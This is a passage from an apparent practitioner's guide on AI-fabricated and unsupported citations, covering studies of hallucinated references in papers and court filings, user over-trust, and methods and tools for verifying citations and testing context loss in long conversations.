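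The estimate also depends on the baseline staying constant. If authors had started citing more unindexed material for some other reason, the method would count that as hallucination too. But the evidence that language models are responsible is fairly good. Fields of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more of these references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The count probably also misses some fabrications. The program accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that enough authors had copied would pass as real.

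The invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the problem is therefore in papers that otherwise look normal, where reviewers have little reason to be suspicious.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how many of these references survive moderation and publication. In 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, the hallucination rate was 4.5 times that of accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still passed moderation. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The two percentages can't be multiplied to estimate how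 many references survive both stages, because they come from different servers and different fields.

Neither arXiv's moderators nor most peer reviewers are expected to look up every reference. In this case, most of the errors got through even though the people downstream were experts and the sources were indexed. That is a reason for operators not to assume that someone downstream will check.

An audit in *The Lancet* counted individual fabrications instead. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, using AI to separate fabrications from formatting problems such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven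 weeks of 2026.

These rates look much lower than Zhao's, and converting them from a share of papers to a share of references widens the gap. The audit found 4,406 fabrications in 2,810 papers and verified 97.1 million references, or about 39 for each paper it checked. At the 2025 rate, that is roughly one fabrication per 11,000 references. Zhao's figure for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about one in 370, some thirty times higher.

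The methods explain at least some of this. The *Lancet* team had to identify each fabrication, while Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the baseline. One reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article argues that the audit left out about 25 million references without a working identifier, where the most obvious fakes would be. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, points out that the AI classifier was validated on only 500 records and that the published letter gives few details of the method. Both studies show a steep rise, but neither rate is reliable enough to quote as the true one. An operator this unsure of a frequency can rank the failures using the low figure and then the high one to see whether the order changes.

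The harm done by an invented reference varies just as widely. In one paper from the audit, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and Topaz thinks a correction is enough when these are incidental to the findings. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue for retracting every affected paper because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz's argument is stronger on harm, because a fake source for a background remark wouldn't change what a doctor does. Review articles are more worrying because other researchers use them as summaries of the evidence, and their fabrication rate was 57% higher than that of other papers.

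Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers at the time of the February 2026 audit. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for invented works, which are listed only because other papers cite them. Even a careful author who searches for such a title will find it there, so uncaught fabrications make later ones harder to catch.

The frequency of fabricated citations has probably changed since these papers were written. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of the citations from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, though some other models still did. Journals take months to publish a paper, so one that appeared in January 2026 may contain references from a model its author stopped using long before. Published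 papers are useful for judging how often errors escape notice, but an operator should measure how often the current product makes them.

### Invented cases in court

Courts are less forgiving than journals, and some errors lead to fines. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by them after the other side couldn't find them. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty. The judge found bad faith because of "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

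The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

The total is still growing, but the quarterly counts for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which fits what Queen and Zou found. But part of the fall may disappear, because many cases evidently reach the database late. The total includes 1,390 cases from 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years, about 250 more than the database held in mid-December 2025. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

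The database can't supply the second factor in the ranking rule. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin says the list does not cover all fake citations, so it records only errors that somebody caught. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of error in incidents up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That order may partly reflect how easy each type is to catch. An opposing lawyer can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it was misrepresented.

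The sanctions give a rough idea of how much harm fabricated citations do. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when asked for copies, the lawyer sent the federal court 1,395 pages that did not include the four cases. She did not admit using AI until the judge asked her at a hearing. The federal court fined her $7,500 and found that she had also misrepresented seven real cases. The suspension was also for other serious misconduct, including neglect of clients, so the invented cases only partly explain it.

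In another recent case, a New York federal judge ended a lawyer's suit over false AI citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The error was expensive even though it was caught. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but sanctioned only two of them, at $3,000. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

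These cases are more severe than most. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 entries in Charlotin's database involving lawyers in the United States. Only 116 were marked as leading to a professional sanction, and 158 had a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. An operator who used only the cases in the news would greatly overestimate the harm. The median dollar figure, however, leaves out suspensions, lost cases and harm to clients.

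People representing themselves were a larger group, with 885 US entries. They are less able than lawyers to recognise a fabricated precedent, and many have no access to a paid legal database to check it. Mistakes by an assistant for the general public can therefore be more likely to go uncaught than the same mistakes by the same model in a law firm.

Invented citations can also mislead people who did not set out to use a chatbot for legal research. In November 2026, two High Court judges in London criticised a senior crown prosecutor's explanation of how she came to cite an invented case. The reference apparently came from an AI answer shown during an ordinary web search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases with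 AI problems in England and Wales in 2026. In one of them, a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

### A wrong answer to a customer

Lawyers and scientists are responsible for what they sign, but a customer who asks a company's chatbot about the company's rules does not have the same responsibility. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved such a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

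Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, and the customer had reasonably relied on that information. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

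The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it. The tribunal rejected this argument because it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the company's website against another.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot from 2022 was probably not built on a large language model. But the decision's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Under that reasoning, a company can owe a customer money when its customer-service assistant gives wrong information about refunds or fees. Each debt is small, but the assistant may give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks.

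### Why people do not check

In all of these settings, somebody could have checked the reply and didn't. Laziness is part of the reason, but experiments show that features of the reply also affect how much people believe it.

Confident wording and length both raise trust. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match how sure the model was, people's estimates improved, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study used models from before 2025, but its finding is about how people judge answers,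 which has changed less than the models have.

The length effect matters to an operator considering adding explanations to make answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers from an assistant. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

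Links don't always help, however. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations reported less trust.

The two results are compatible because reading sources can help people reject a wrong answer, while just seeing a link reassures them and may make reading seem unnecessary. Ding and colleagues let participants choose whether to open the citations, so some of those who did may already have been suspicious. People in an experiment also know that someone is studying their judgement, and a student with an essay due tomorrow is likely to check less than they did. Until there is evidence in the product's own logs that people open the links, the safest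 assumption for the ranking rule is that adding them does not change the chance of an uncaught error.

Errors also survive because the answers containing them are mostly correct. Suppose an author gets a list of 40 references from an assistant, two of them invented, and looks up five at random. There is a 76% chance that all five are real, which gives the author good reason to trust the rest. If 20 were invented, the same check would almost certainly find at least one. Better models may therefore make an error less frequent but more likely to go unnoticed, since people who keep finding nothing wrong tend to stop looking. Nobody has measured how far the second effect offsets the first, so an operator should estimate both the error rate and the chance of missing an error again after each change of model.

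Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates of hallucinated references in papers by larger teams than in those by one or a few authors, which suggests that having more readers helps. Authors with little published work were also more likely to cite works that don't exist, perhaps because they don't know the literature well enough to notice an unfamiliar title. The comparison is observational, and larger teams may use AI less to find references.

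Training and written policies do not always prevent these failures. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the subcommittee on AI at his own firm. Over 200 people there had received training, and a policy on AI was already in place. When the lawyer was told that his filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. To correct the account, he would have had to read them. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

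## Checking whether a citation exists and supports the claim

A search for those invented cases and papers would have found nothing, and software can run the same search before a reply reaches the user. Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes more work. Knowing how these errors arise helps an operator decide what to check.

### Why models invent references

A model recalls a reference well only if it appeared often in the training text, and most papers are rarely cited. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, without search. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but got details wrong, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate details (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation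 count). Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the reference almost word for word.

Models get some parts of a reference right more often than others. In Niimi's test, titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than journals and volume numbers did, and years were unreliable at every citation count. The method favours titles, because Niimi counted a paper as real only if its title matched. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examined 108,000 references from nine models and found that author names were wrong far more often than any other field. These results could both be true if models get first authors right more often than co-authors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* provides some evidence for this. Its measure of author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6% when the scoring required every surname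 instead of only the first, so checking the first author alone will miss many corrupted citations.

The format of a citation is much easier for a model to learn than the details of a particular paper, because every bibliography repeats the format. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 produced a citation that combined surnames from one real study, the start of a title from another and the name of a real journal. Chen and colleagues found that citation style made no measurable difference to the errors, so asking for a different style is unlikely to help.

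Asking for references also contributes to fabrication, because the model is expected to give one even when it has none. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models without search and collected 69,557 references. In a control condition, the instructions explicitly told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requests cause the fabrication, but the control shows only that the models followed that instruction. It doesn't show what they do when a user simply asks a question.

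Naser also told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight. If only five papers meet that condition, a model can't follow both instructions. Operators write similar instructions when they demand "three sources for every answer". *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while prompts without them more often produced unsupported claims. Dropping the demand may therefore reduce invalid references but increase unsupported claims.

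Naser's rates depend heavily on the definition of a match. Each reference got up to 60 points for the similarity of its title to a record in one of three indexes, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year. Any reference that scored under 80 counted as hallucinated. But a model with web search examined 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them to be real. The last column below counts those near matches as real, so it is closer to the share of works that don't exist.

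| Model | Hallucinated, under 80 points | Hallucinated, under 65 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

By the stricter count, the rate was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering, which has less of its literature openly online. The rate was higher for requests for recent papers (74.1%) than for classic ones (55.0%). Both figures are above the overall rate of about 42%, probably because other prompts let the models choose from a supplied list of papers. Recall from memory was therefore worse than the overall rate suggests.

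Naser left out the largest frontier models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and Queen and Zou found that two much newer models rarely fabricate references. The rates are therefore a poor guide to a current product, but the pattern is still useful for choosing test questions that cover obscure topics, cover recent work or ask for a fixed number of references.

### The check, step by step

1. Parse the reply into separate references, and note which claim each one is meant to support.
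2. Look up each reference in several indexes.
3. Compare it with the closest record, field by field.
4. Open the source.
5. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
6. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.

The first three steps catch fabricated and corrupted citations, and the last three catch unsupported ones. For example, suppose the student wants to support the sentence "Later start times raise teenagers' grades" with the invented reference Ferrant and Oduya (2011), "Later Classes and Course Results among Adult Learners", Journal of School Timetabling.

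Parsing the citation gives two surnames, a year, a title and a journal, with no DOI. Parsing is easy in a chat, where the product has the text, and harder with a PDF, where columns and page breaks split references. If the parser cuts a title in half, a real paper will look invented. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) found that a parser using fixed rules extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% when a language model reread the text.

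Matching a reference to its claim causes errors too. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tells its annotators to look beyond the marked sentence, because the relevant citation may be in an earlier paragraph or a list at the end. In those cases, a program that checks only the marked sentence would report the citation as missing. A rule that applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it can link a source to claims it wasn't cited for.

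In the example, no index lists the paper by Ferrant and Oduya, which is good evidence of fabrication but not proof. In the BibTeX study, where all the papers were real, 11.1% of database lookups returned nothing. The share was 14.7% for recent papers and 18.2% in artificial intelligence, where many works are preprints or workshop papers. Searching several indexes reduces these false alarms, but it also gives an invented work more chances to match, since Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. An entry based only on citations should not count as a match.

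*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, classified a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and the entry contained demonstrably false details. An incomplete reference to an identifiable work did not count. Such caution makes sense before accusing an author. An assistant can be stricter, because the user loses little if it leaves out a reference it can't find.

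The closest record in the example is Ferrant and Lisle (2017), "Later Classes and Course Grades among Adolescents", which is also invented but treated here as real. The two titles contain ten different words between them and share five, which earns 30 of Naser's 60 title points. One shared author out of two might earn 10 more, and the wrong year earns none. A total of 40 points out of 100 means this is not the cited paper.

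The same scoring can reject a real reference. If the authors and year are correct but a missing subtitle leaves only five of nine title words in common, the score is 73, and the reference counts as hallucinated under the strict rule. Nicknames, transliterated names, and preprints that later appeared in a journal under a different year also cause false alarms. Checks miss fabricated references when the rules are too lenient or test only whether a DOI works, since a working DOI may belong to another paper. In the BibTeX study, entries with the wrong year also had the wrong DOI 91% of the time. The study recommends comparing author, venue and year, which is enough to show that an entry describes a different paper.

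Suppose the assistant offers the 2017 paper instead. Its details are correct, so the product opens it. A paywall or a block on automated visitors can make a real page look unavailable. A failed download does not count as a contradiction under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports. A page can also load but show only an abstract, in which case the verdict should be that there isn't enough material.

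The next step is to find the relevant passage. It may not use the words of the claim, so the annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* search for paraphrases. A program that searches for "grades" would miss a table headed "course marks". Long sources cause false alarms if the grader is given only the beginning.

In the example, the paper reports that students slept half an hour longer but their marks did not change. The paper therefore contradicts the student's sentence, even though it exists, is cited with the right details, and is about teenagers and later start times. A hurried grader could easily pass the citation because the topic fits. *CompareDR* asks its grader to choose between supported, partly supported, contradicted and insufficient material. If the paper had found better grades in mathematics only, the verdict would be "partly supported", and the student could correct her sentence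 by adding "in mathematics".

### How well the lookup tools work

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 33 had problems, from incorrect details to works nobody could find.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
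| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete records. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. But if RefChecker's rates held for a product in which 1% of references are faulty, then out of every 1,000 references it would catch ten faulty ones and wrongly flag about 500 sound ones.

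A checker that relies on one index can still catch most fabricated citations. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that uses only Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, and flagged 94 of 100 known fabrications. However, the catch rate doesn't measure false alarms, which are likely to be a narrow index's biggest weakness.

CiteTracer, the checker that Li and colleagues built in 2026, is much more accurate. It starts with the source that takes the least work to search and stops once it confirms the reference. It searches its own store of verified references first, then any link in the reference, then eight scholarly databases, and finally the open web. Fixed rules compare the reference's fields with what it finds. Language models handle the cases the rules don't settle, with separate graders for references that look real, uncertain or hallucinated.

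Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 references. They made these from real references, usually by changing a single field. When given the references as structured text, CiteTracer caught 1,154 of the 1,156 with a verifiable error. It accepted 965 of the 1,023 sound ones and labelled 34 as hallucinated and 24 as uncertain. Of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers, it labelled 929 as hallucinated and 28 as uncertain.

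GPT-5.5, a general chatbot given the same audit instructions, came fairly close to CiteTracer on the clear cases. It caught 1,118 of the 1,156 errors and called 60 sound references hallucinated. The two differed most on the 271 references for which the evidence was inconclusive, such as one with a page number that no database records. CiteTracer marked all of them as uncertain, while GPT-5.5 marked 78 as uncertain and 174 as hallucinated. An operator who already has a capable model with search could start with that and add an "uncertain" category, but would need to test the instructions for using it.

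Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Hallucinator caught 29 of 33 faulty references in Badalova and Mayr's test but only 283 of 1,156 in Li and colleagues' test. It relies on title and author, and most of the errors in the second test were in other parts of the reference. CiteTracer's false alarms also matter more than its 97% accuracy suggests. If ten references in a thousand are bad, it will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 33 sound ones as hallucinated. A person should still check the flagged references before anyone is blamed.

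### Detectors that need no lookup

An operator can also check whether different models name the same title. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model named matched a real work. The share was 87.4% for titles that two models named, 91.8% for exactly three, and 95.6% for three or more.

A similar check is to ask one model the same question several times. Naser asked each question three times and found that 28.6% of the references that appeared only once matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. A model tends to repeat a reference it has learned well, whereas the references it invents change with its random choice of words.

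Both filters discard real papers that only one model knows or that a model recalls only once. These are often the obscure works a user needs help with. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Different models can distort the same real title in different ways, and each version then counts as an unmatched title from one model. If the figures include the prompts that supplied a list of papers, some of the agreement comes from the list.

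Agreement between models can't rule out an error they share. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes a nonexistent work, "Education Governance and Datafication", that is repeatedly attributed to two real researchers, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. It recurs because the names, journals and keywords are all real and fit together so well. Once people have cited such a work, it can enter the training text of later models. Agreement between models from the same family is especially weak evidence. Naser found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%. Agreement also doesn't show that the year is right or that the paper supports the claim.

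Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, from which it takes 27 features, such as the number of authors, the length of the journal's name and whether a DOI is present. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.876, which means that it would give a randomly chosen hallucinated reference a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one about 88% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so an operator still has to choose a cut-off score and count the false alarms it causes.

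The classifier's AUC averaged 0.834 on references from models left out of its training data, but was only 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. A product that changes models may therefore lose much of the classifier's benefit without its developers noticing. The labels are also a problem, because the training data counted near matches as hallucinated. The classifier learned that hallucinated references have fewer authors and rarely contain "et al.", but a shortened author list also lowers a real paper's matching score, so the classifier may partly be detecting careless references to real works. It is fast and uses little compute, so it can help decide which references to look up first, but it shouldn't be used to decide which ones exist.

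### Links that lead nowhere

Products with search usually cite web pages. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links given by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had ever existed. Between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy, so they were probably made up.

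This method wrongly counts a real page as invented if nobody archived it, and an invented address as live if the website returns a page for every request. Rao and colleagues left out links that returned an "access forbidden" error, because a check with a real browser showed that 99.7% of those pages were live.

Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for models that search and answer directly. But almost three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. The design of the particular agent therefore seems to matter more than the category. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once worked, which suggests that it found them in an outdated index. Four of the OpenAI search models gave no dead links that had once worked,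 so they apparently invented every dead link they gave. The remedy for outdated links is a fresher index, and the remedy for invented links is a rule that the model may cite only addresses that the search returned.

In a second test, with questions from 32 fields, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro were dead, compared with 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare, so an overall average can hide a high rate in a field where errors are especially dangerous.

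Dead links are the easiest citation failure to repair. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, though most of a sample of these were live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its links were still dead at the end. With a weak model, having the software delete dead links is safer than asking the model to do it.

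### Inserting the record instead of writing it

Search also doesn't guarantee correct details. The BibTeX study gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers, with search turned on, and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format that stores every detail in a labelled field. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Most of the faulty fields were missing, and only 1.8% of all fields were fabricated.

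The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, yet accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for those from 2025 and 2026. Page numbers were right for only 41.4% of the recent papers. The models often seem to have found the right paper and then written its details from memory. The router decides when to search, but the product also has to make sure the model uses what it finds.

The remedy is to fetch the details from a database, which the study tried in two ways. In the first, two of the models could call a lookup tool while they searched and wrote. This corrected 43.4% of their errors but introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. In the second, each of the three models wrote an entry, the software fetched the database record, and the model then revised its entry against the record in a separate step. This corrected 52.3% of the errors and introduced errors into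 only 0.8% of the correct fields. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

The researchers attribute the 27-point gain to separating search from revision, but the second method had another advantage. In the published procedure, its software starts the lookup from the benchmark's own web address, DOI or title for the paper, while the model in the first method had to find the paper before it could look up the record. A real product starts from whatever the user typed, so its gain should be smaller. The researchers also built their answer key largely from the service that supplied the records. This is less of a worry because the gain was no smaller in the fields where they had a second source to check against.

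Some errors remained because the model still wrote the final entry. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, the software exported the records directly, and 82.7% of entries were perfect, compared with 28.2% with web search alone. That test used 104 computer-science papers and deliberately vague descriptions, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 78.3%.

Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes how to apply the same idea to ordinary prose. Each document that the search returns gets an ID. The model writes its sentence and adds only the ID. Ordinary software then checks that the ID belongs to a document the search returned, and replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model never writes an author, a year or a page number, so it can't get them wrong, and the check catches any ID it invents. This is probably the best single defence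 against fabricated and corrupted citations, if the database is correct and covers what users ask about. The model can still put a valid ID after a sentence that the document doesn't support.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In products with search, unsupported citations are now a larger problem than nonexistent ones. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models searched the web and wrote cited reports on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its citation and tested the link. Language models then judged whether the cited page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

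| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks a few links and glances at the pages will find almost nothing wrong. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of its cited sentences passed the last test. Newer models have since replaced these, and the exact rates may have changed.

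More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when combining information from many pages. If so, an operator should be wary of a "more thorough" setting until someone has checked its citations.

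The scoring may exaggerate the fall. The program applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so a report with fewer citations per sentence will fail more often. The grader also gave a fact zero whether the source contradicted it, the source did not contain it, or the grader was unsure. The researchers adjusted the grader after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but they do not report how often it agreed with people afterwards.

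*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of existing works that three Chinese models had given in answer to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. The failure rate is therefore 16% or 63%, depending on whether partial support counts as a failure. A second grader, Claude Opus, put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. An operator should report partial support separately and use the same grader when comparing two versions of a product.

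*OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and the quality of the evidence behind the rest of the answer, so reviewers still need to check the citations when the rest of the answer looks sound.

The claim and the citation need separate verdicts, because one can be right when the other is wrong. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports could not be confirmed from their citations. One report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but cited the authority's own page, which gives the date as 3 November. Checking only whether the cited page exists would miss this error. Another report correctly gave the price of a takeover as $35 billion but cited a page that had apparently never existed, which a check of the price alone would miss.

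Many research products divide the work among several models, so the operator also needs to know which one introduced an error. In the systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines, a planner model assigns the work, researcher models write short notes with citations, and a writer model turns the notes into a report. The annotators compare each sentence of the report with the plan and the notes. If a date is right in the notes but wrong in the report, the writer model introduced the error. Better instructions for the writer model won't help if the note was already wrong. Operators can make this comparison only if the product saves the notes.

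The product can make support easier to check by saving the exact passage behind each claim. Anthropic offers developers a feature that links each citation to particular characters in a document. Software can then easily confirm that the quoted words are there, which rules out invented quotations. Someone still has to judge whether the words support the claim, and seeing the surrounding paragraphs helps. In the student's example, a passage saying that later classes "may improve grades" could come from the paper's introduction, several pages before the result showing that they didn't.

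## Testing for context loss

The made-up reference that the assistant gave the student also didn't meet her condition about teenagers, which no citation check would catch. The product may have cut the condition from the context window or lost it in compaction, or the model may have had it and not used it. A fourth common cause of context loss is that the assistant wrongly guesses what the user wants before they have finished explaining, then keeps building on the guess.

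To tell these apart, an operator can read the exact text the model received in a failed conversation, then rerun the conversation with one thing changed.

| Cause | What the model received | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Text cut from the window | Neither her message nor a summary of it | Put a made-up detail in the first message, fill the window, then ask for the detail |
| Detail lost in compaction | A summary without her condition | Add the condition after the summary and see whether the reply follows it |
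| Text present but not used | Her message in full | Send all her messages as a single message in a new conversation |
| Early wrong assumption | Her message in full, and earlier replies based on a wrong guess | Keep her messages but replace each earlier reply with "Acknowledged" |

The last two causes can be hard to tell apart by reading. If the assistant succeeds when everything arrives in one message, the request was clear enough and the problem is in the conversation. If it also succeeds when its old replies are removed, those replies were misleading it. If it still fails without them, it is probably overlooking something the student wrote. Replies vary from run to run, so each version, including the unchanged conversation, should run about ten times.

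### Text that the product cuts or summarises away

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added conditions such as "show me the draft before sending" to the start of conversations about 100,000 tokens long. When the software kept only the last five turns, almost none of the conditions survived.

Text can also be cut during compaction. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding assistant that drops the oldest turns if the history is too long for the model that writes the summary. The summary can't cover those turns, so an operator should save the model's input as well as its output.

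The compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of the conditions on average. Results for one model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material and the summary prompt. Ordinary chats were the hardest material, but the researchers made each long chat by joining about 128 unrelated ones, which is harder to summarize than most conversations.

An assistant may do the right thing without being told, so a condition's survival doesn't show whether it changed the assistant's behaviour. The researchers therefore also measured how often a model complied when the condition was never given, when it was given before compaction, and when it was added after the summary.

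effective retention = (given before compaction − no condition) ÷ (added after the summary − no condition)

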